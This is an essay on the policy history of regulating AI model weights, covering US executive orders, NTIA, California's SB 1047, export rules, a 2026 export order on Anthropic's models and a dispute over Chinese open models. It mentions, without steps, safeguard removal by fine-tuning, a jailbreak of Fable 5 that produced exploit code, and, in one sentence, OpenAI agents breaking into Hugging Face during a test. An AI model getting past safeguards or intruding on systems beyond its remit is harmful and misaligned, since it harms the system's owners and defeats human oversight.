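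Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak in June 2023. That September they proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to get a licence, but the proposal did not become law. The leak had shown that a rule on weights would have to apply before release. That stage was a chokepoint because few companies could afford to train a leading model.

### The 2023 order

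President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used this chokepoint only to collect information. It covered "dual-use" models. GitHub's *NTIA Submission 2024* (2024) quotes the order's definition of these models, which is based on their size, wide range of uses and performance "at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Until the Commerce Department wrote a better test, the order applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.

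The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach 10²⁶, a developer with 16,000 of the best AI chips of 2023, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, would have had to run them for six months.

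Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how their models performed in safety tests. They could still publish the weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, so it didn't need a vote in Congress. President Trump was therefore able to revoke it on his own authority, which he did on his first day in office in January 2025.

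### What the NTIA recommended

The order also called for the Commerce Department's advice on weights that anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, requested comments and received more than 330, including some from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic (Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*).

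NTIA considered three options: restrict the availability of weights, monitor the models and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended monitoring, with no restriction "at this time".

NTIA based this on what Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes as a marginal risk analysis. The analysis counts only the risk that open weights add. If a hosted model or a web search would give a criminal the same help, publishing the weights adds little risk. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can understate the combined risk of a series. If each of ten models makes some kind of attack 1% easier than the one before, no single release looks worth stopping, but together they make the attack more than 10% easier.

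The agency accepted that developers cannot withdraw released weights or see what people do with them, and that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model in 2023 for less than $200. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, listed scams, fake sexual images and help with cyberattacks among the likely misuses, and said that open models could help American adversaries keep up in AI research.

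NTIA was also cautious about the benefits. Meta and other supporters argued that open weights prevent a few companies from dominating AI, but the agency thought they were unlikely to change the advanced end of the industry much, since few organisations could afford the chips. Its main difficulty was measurement, and Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its finding that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

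NTIA advised the government to gather and evaluate evidence, then restrict weights later if warranted. It also conceded that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. This advice depends on a restriction still being possible once the government has the evidence, which Collingridge's dilemma gives reason to doubt.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause or enable a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

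Fenwick, a Silicon Valley law firm, thought the bill could greatly affect the publication of open weights, even though it did not mention them as a target. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, which excluded weights that others had downloaded. He also made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result.

Liability for cheaper modifications remained uncertain. If someone spent $200 removing a model's safeguards and then used it in an attack, a court might ask whether the original developer should have foreseen this. Open-model developers said that no company would publish weights if it faced that risk. Wiener's supporters replied that a company should not make an irreversible release unless it could show reasonable care to prevent mass deaths. Both sides had a point, and the dispute depended on how a jury would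 interpret "reasonable", which nobody could predict.

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several of California's Democratic members of Congress. Anthropic said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly approved the bill by about three to one, and the legislature passed it on 29 August 2024.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller one in a risky setting could do as much harm. That objection would have applied equally if every model had been closed. In September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. A developer that meets those requirements can publish its weights.

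### Export category 4E091

The Biden administration went further in its last week. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that covered both AI chips and model weights. The rule warned that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

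The rule put weights on the export control list for the first time, as category 4E091. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. According to BIS (2025), exporters needed a licence for every country. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, were exempt if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Officials would by default refuse a licence to everyone else.

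BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. Nearly every leading developer used such chips, so BIS's authority over chips would have let it restrict their models as well.

The storage conditions show what officials were worried about. Weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the whole model in six months, it had to pass through a narrow, carefully checked interface. A model the size of Llama 3.1, at two bytes per parameter, fills 810 gigabytes, so that condition would apply to any connection faster than about 51 kilobytes a second. The conditions were a defence against theft, and they left customers free to use a model over the internet. (An export order on Anthropic's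 hosted models followed in June 2026.)

Three exclusions narrowed the category:

- **Published weights.** The rule did not control weights that the developer had made available to the public.
- **Closed models no better than published ones.** BIS compared models by their results on widely used benchmarks. If the best published model was as good as a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models below that figure needed no licence.
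- **Closed models built on published weights.** These were exempt if the extra training stayed below a limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gives the limit as 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25%.

The first exclusion would have let an American company post its most advanced weights online for anybody to download, including the Chinese army, even though the company would have needed a licence to send the same weights to a bank in Poland and would probably not have got one.

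The second exclusion worked like an automatic test of foreign availability. In the 1990s officials could argue for years about whether foreign encryption was as good as American encryption. Under this exclusion, each better open model would exempt some closed ones, whether Meta or a Chinese company released it.

BIS gave reasons for exempting both open weights and weaker closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an online essay, quotes the rule's preamble as finding that the economic and social benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". That judgement was provisional, like NTIA's six months earlier. BIS also reasoned that a hostile government would have no motive to steal a weaker closed model when it could download a better open one. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds a political reason for exempting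 open weights, the intense backlash that SB 1047 had met for including open models.

BIS acknowledged that no existing model met the definition. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. The weights control would therefore have had no immediate effect, while the chip controls would have affected sales at once. Chip companies protested, as did friendly countries left off the list of 18. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

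That announcement did not repeal the rule, and a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that it was still legally in effect (Congressional Record, 2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and noted that nobody had ever enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same regulation deleted category 4E091 but kept and extended controls on chips. Since the protests were mostly about chips, the rule's failure is weak evidence of whether a control on closed weights could have lasted.

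### Europe's exemption and Washington's endorsement

The European Union came closest to a binding limit on open release. Its AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. France and Germany pressed for lighter rules during the negotiations, partly to help European start-ups such as Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

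The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training passes 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not forbid publication, but risks are much harder to reduce after release, so the duty to reduce them may discourage some developers from publishing their largest models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced open-weight model.

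In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which endorsed open weights. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their weights and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that start-ups could use these models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses with sensitive data could run them privately, and that American open models might become global standards. Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

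### Why no limit passed

Officials kept opposition down partly by setting thresholds above anything that developers had published.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Largest published model at the time | Its training, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi | 4% |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | 10²⁶ | Llama 3.1 405B | 38% |
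| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Llama 3.1 405B | 38% |
| EU systemic-risk duties, August 2025 | 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 380% |

Such a rule has few immediate losers, but it also has no effect until models grow, and by then more businesses may use them. The amount of computation used in training also doesn't track a model's abilities very closely. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model that competed with leading closed ones. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

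Weak evidence of harm explains NTIA's choice well, but it cannot be the only reason officials did not restrict open weights. In January 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reported that teams planning a hypothetical biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. Yet a year later BIS proposed to license closed weights without proof of harm, relying on forecasts when no model met its definition.

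The difference was probably that open weights had more defenders. Just Security counted at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama series. That number measures popularity more than dependence, since many of the models were experiments that nobody would have paid to replace. But their makers, along with universities and start-ups, gave Meta allies that a company with closed weights would not have had. Groups with no product to sell also supported open weights. The Open Technology Institute, for example, welcomed NTIA's findings in New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). As with the Clipper chip, supporters came together before the market they were defending had fully developed. Lobbying for open models cannot explain all the opposition to restrictions, though, since OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047 while keeping their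 best weights closed.

Competition with China supplied arguments both for and against restricting model weights. In May 2024 a House committee voted overwhelmingly for a bill that would have made it easier to control AI exports. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use. In January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI imports from China and exports to it, including open models. Neither bill became law. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, published a week after the Diffusion rule, strengthened the argument against restrictions, which was that if Americans stopped publishing models, the world would build on Chinese ones. R1 came too late to explain why BIS excluded open weights, but it helps explain the plan of July 2025.

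The influence of free speech concerns is harder to trace. No court had ruled on whether publishing weights is protected speech. The encryption cases of the 1990s offered some support for protecting it, but they concerned source code, which programmers can read, whereas nobody can read the ideas in a model's billions of numbers. American export rules generally do not cover published information. Officials made an exception for encryption software in 1996 and spent the next four years in court over it, but they made no such exception for weights in 2025.

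Low dependence therefore did not lead to a restriction, just as it had not when the NSA tried to control cryptographic research in the 1970s. A restriction would have disrupted little, but that gave lawmakers no reason to want one. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 had changed the political mood and specialists had proposals ready, but there was no disaster to serve as the problem.

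This is still an incomplete test of whether there was an early window for restrictions, because neither Congress nor the European Parliament voted on a plain ban on publishing powerful weights. The nearest equivalent was in California, where large majorities in the legislature passed a bill that many developers expected to deter open release, but the governor vetoed it.

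## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's hosted models

In June 2026 the United States enforced an export control on access to an AI model for the first time. The order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models hosted by Anthropic. Within hours of receiving it, Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide. The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later.

### A voluntary review, then a letter

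On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

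The order added that nothing in that section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later described this as a ban on mandatory licensing, but the wording is narrower. The section creates no licensing power, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, which include the Commerce Department's export controls.

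Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

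The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it cut off everyone's access to both models, though its older models stayed available.

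### The disputed jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, who could download Kimi. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government's letter contained no technical evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, told a House committee in July that the department based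 the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

Officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A better safeguard on Fable 5 would not have addressed that concern.

### Is using a model an export?

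Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies.

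The harder legal problem was whether Anthropic was exporting anything. American export rules cover sending a controlled item abroad and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions, but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a release, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology does not count.

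BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have it.

Commerce could answer that a user can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that an engineer can also laboriously reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

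Another defence of the order is that a dangerous answer could itself be an export. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers this arguable and calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible". But this argument would most naturally justify blocking only dangerous answers. To justify blocking all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. A control on the weights alone, like the one in the Diffusion rule, would have had a stronger legal basis but would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers.

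The critics seem to have the better argument, mainly because BIS had told companies the opposite for years. No court has decided the question, so Commerce can try the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

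### Costs within days

Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* notes that the model had been available for little more than three days. Some customers may have started using it without choosing to, because their software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that called either model and reroute or disable it. Companies could move to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but some would first have to check their contracts, data rules and validation procedures.

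The order also barred foreign employees from using their own company's product. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. They conclude that such a ban locks out most of the engineers, which is too strong, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But the employees it did cover could have included people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

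Competitors advertised their independence from Washington almost at once. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which customers could run on their own machines, and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. Models like these take too long to train to have been created in response, so the order can have affected only their timing and marketing. The marketing still shows what the sellers thought customers were worried about.

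Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". None of this shows that many customers switched in June, and most would have needed more than 18 days to do so.

### How the order ended

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. They asked for answers by 26 June. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they wrote that businesses, public agencies and researchers had "come to rely on" frontier AI systems.

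On that day Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

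In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. It promised to:

- give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with staff to help the testers;
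- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide research teams and computing power for joint work on security;
- help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of work between Anthropic and the government. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refused harmless coding requests more often, so customers got back a slightly less useful model.

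### OpenAI's delayed release

Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI complied, giving GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. After more government testing, the company scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

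The White House denied having cleared the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios. That was formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic declined a similar request. Kessler made the threat fairly plain at the July hearing when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

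### Why it lasted 18 days

Officials released Mythos 5 to a vetted list four days before they released Fable 5, which had many more users. If pressure from dependent users had ended the order, they would probably have released Fable 5 first. GPT-5.6, which nobody outside its testers depended on yet, still took 13 days to get from limited preview to general release, not much less than the 18 days for Anthropic's models. Two cases are too few to be sure, but the delays look more like the time that tests and negotiations take than like a response to customers.

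The security concern explains part of the timing. The new filter dealt with the technique that Amazon had reported, and officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it met their concerns, according to Fortune (2026). But on the first day, an official had told Axios that the models would stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. The government is unlikely to have done this in 18 days.

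Bargaining explains more of the outcome. Anthropic's promises about testing future models went well beyond repairing one jailbreak, and it had strong reasons to make them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government's power to turn off Anthropic's best product at any moment was a serious risk to disclose to investors. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also stayed in the background of the talks, which reduced friction.

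Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If so, dependence may have mattered more broadly, because the concern would be more about future customers everywhere than about the businesses that had lost Fable 5.

The case is a weak test of whether a government can withdraw a model that people depend on. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is how many could use it. Few could have rebuilt their work around it in three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Withdrawing every Claude model after hospitals and banks had used them for years would be a very different decision.

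The order is much stronger evidence about enforceability. One letter to Anthropic made a model unavailable worldwide within an evening, which no encryption rule of the 1990s could have done to PGP. This worked because Anthropic had not published the model's weights. Developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

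The order worked less well for its stated purpose of restricting foreigners' access. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it had to cut off both. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to a hosted model may be harder to regulate than software. That may be right about sorting users by nationality, but the events of 12 June show that a hosted model is easier to turn off than software.

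### The case for a clear statute

Anthropic objected more to how the government had used its power than to the power itself. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing for such a power, with protection against political favouritism. That protection mattered to Anthropic because it was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process.

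Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision in the June letter, and said the rules did not require them to. Anthropic did not know beforehand which abilities would trigger a ban, and its competitors could not tell whether the same test applied to them. A statute could specify which abilities trigger a ban and which companies the test covers, and give companies a way to appeal.

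Among opponents, Sacks worried that the biggest laboratories would gain control of a licensing system and use it against smaller rivals. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A private letter can also be issued quickly, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use, though Congress could pass a law that allows emergency orders and requires a prompt review afterwards.

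In July, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu was one of the four who had questioned Lutnick. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). As described, the bill would not have covered Fable 5, because its jailbreak had led to no known attack.

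## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that cost far less to use than American models of similar ability. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites three independent rankings that put K3 first, second and third. Moonshot said the model still trailed the strongest closed models. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

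Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because it had not released its weights, but nobody could switch off Kimi K3 once other people had copies. The American government still had some power over who ran it, because most businesses would have to rent machines from a cloud company to use a model that large. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 5.6 terabytes, about seven times as much as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

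### The options in Washington

Some officials had been trying to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from that year:

- **Trade blacklist.** The Commerce Department would put several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.
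- **Security advisory.** The NSA and the White House's cyber office would publish a warning about the laboratories, which would discourage American companies from using their models.
- **Executive order.** American companies could host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach.
- **Supply-chain rules.** Commerce would use its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains against Chinese open models.

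Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some had left the White House, and Kimi K3 gave their opponents a new argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating what to do. Their options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

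Putting a laboratory on the Entity List would probably not cut off American access to its models, although Axios' sources expected it to. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a model sends the company nothing. Zhipu, the Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, was already on the list, yet two big American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, had built in its models, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out. In July Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It had tried closed models first, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Running on Hugging Face's own machines, GLM-5.2 helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

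Sanctions would have had more effect on Kimi K3 because of its licence. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3 commercially. Sanctions could forbid that agreement, so they would have stopped a large cloud company from selling Kimi K3 as a service more easily than they would have stopped a manufacturer from running its own copy.

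Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said it had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, and Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Moonshot denied it. Distillation is hard to believe as an explanation for the whole model, because the public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 appeared. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought distillation from Fable 5 had probably had no effect. Even Dean Ball, who works for Moonshot's competitor OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

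### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights let a business use a cheap model for routine work and pay for an expensive one only when a problem needs it. They said open weights also let businesses keep control of their data and avoid getting locked into one provider. The signatories conceded that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability.

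Most of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that open models run on, whichever country the models come from. Microsoft and IBM rent out computing power. Replit and Perplexity build products on other developers' models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that do the same. Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop open models, so a ban that removed only their Chinese competitors might have helped them. The word "China" does not appear in the letter, which probably made it easier for all of them to sign.

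The coalition had 32 signatories by the end of the first day, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google joined over the weekend but Anthropic did not. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to a Microsoft figure reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

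OpenAI's signature fits poorly with the New York Times account, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the government to restrict their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. An Axios source said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation. The company said Chinese progress called for a national framework and was not an argument against openness.

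### The retreat and the August framework

After the outcry, the administration set aside the idea of a ban for the time being and concentrated on making American models more competitive. It also separated two complaints that officials had been treating as one. Kratsios praised open models and ordinary distillation, and condemned only covert distillation. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six leading Chinese developers of large-scale distillation from American models. This was a version of the mildest of the four shelved ideas from 2025, an advisory about Chinese laboratories.

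Industry pressure probably caused much of the retreat, but it came mainly from suppliers. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their lead. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose use of Chinese models the House later documented, were not among the first 25 signatories. Olson's theory of lobbying predicts this pattern. Diplomacy may have helped too, since industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. No general ban had followed by early December.

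In August the administration finished the voluntary review of advanced models that the president had ordered in June. The White House kept the framework secret, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it includes an explicit statement that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them.

That statement protects open models less than it seems to. It covers how officials interpret one voluntary document, and Commerce keeps its powers under other laws. It also applies to models that are already public, so officials could presumably still ask an American company to hold back unpublished weights. The GPT-5.6 case in June showed that a request can be enough.

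Chinese developers were never likely to take part in the framework. It works because American companies want to stay on good terms with their government, and Moonshot doesn't have that incentive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. He thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

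### How much American companies depend on these models

In April 2026 two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)). They examined three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

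- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, roughly one a second. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer identified it.
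- **DoorDash** had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

DoorDash's answer is the most useful of the three because it addresses how hard it would be to switch. At the $5,000 minimum, twenty-five model families could have cost as little as $125,000 altogether, so the number alone doesn't establish heavy dependence. One six-month replacement is a nuisance for a company of that size. Airbnb's volumes show how much it uses its models, not how hard they would be to replace. The company would have to customise and test another model, but could still train it on its own support records.

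The Anysphere case is closer to infrastructure, because programmers who picked Cursor never chose a Chinese model. They might not notice if the base model changed, as long as the replacement was as good. But that condition is hard to meet. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). So a ban would cost many companies money every month, through worse results or higher prices, even if switching took only an afternoon.

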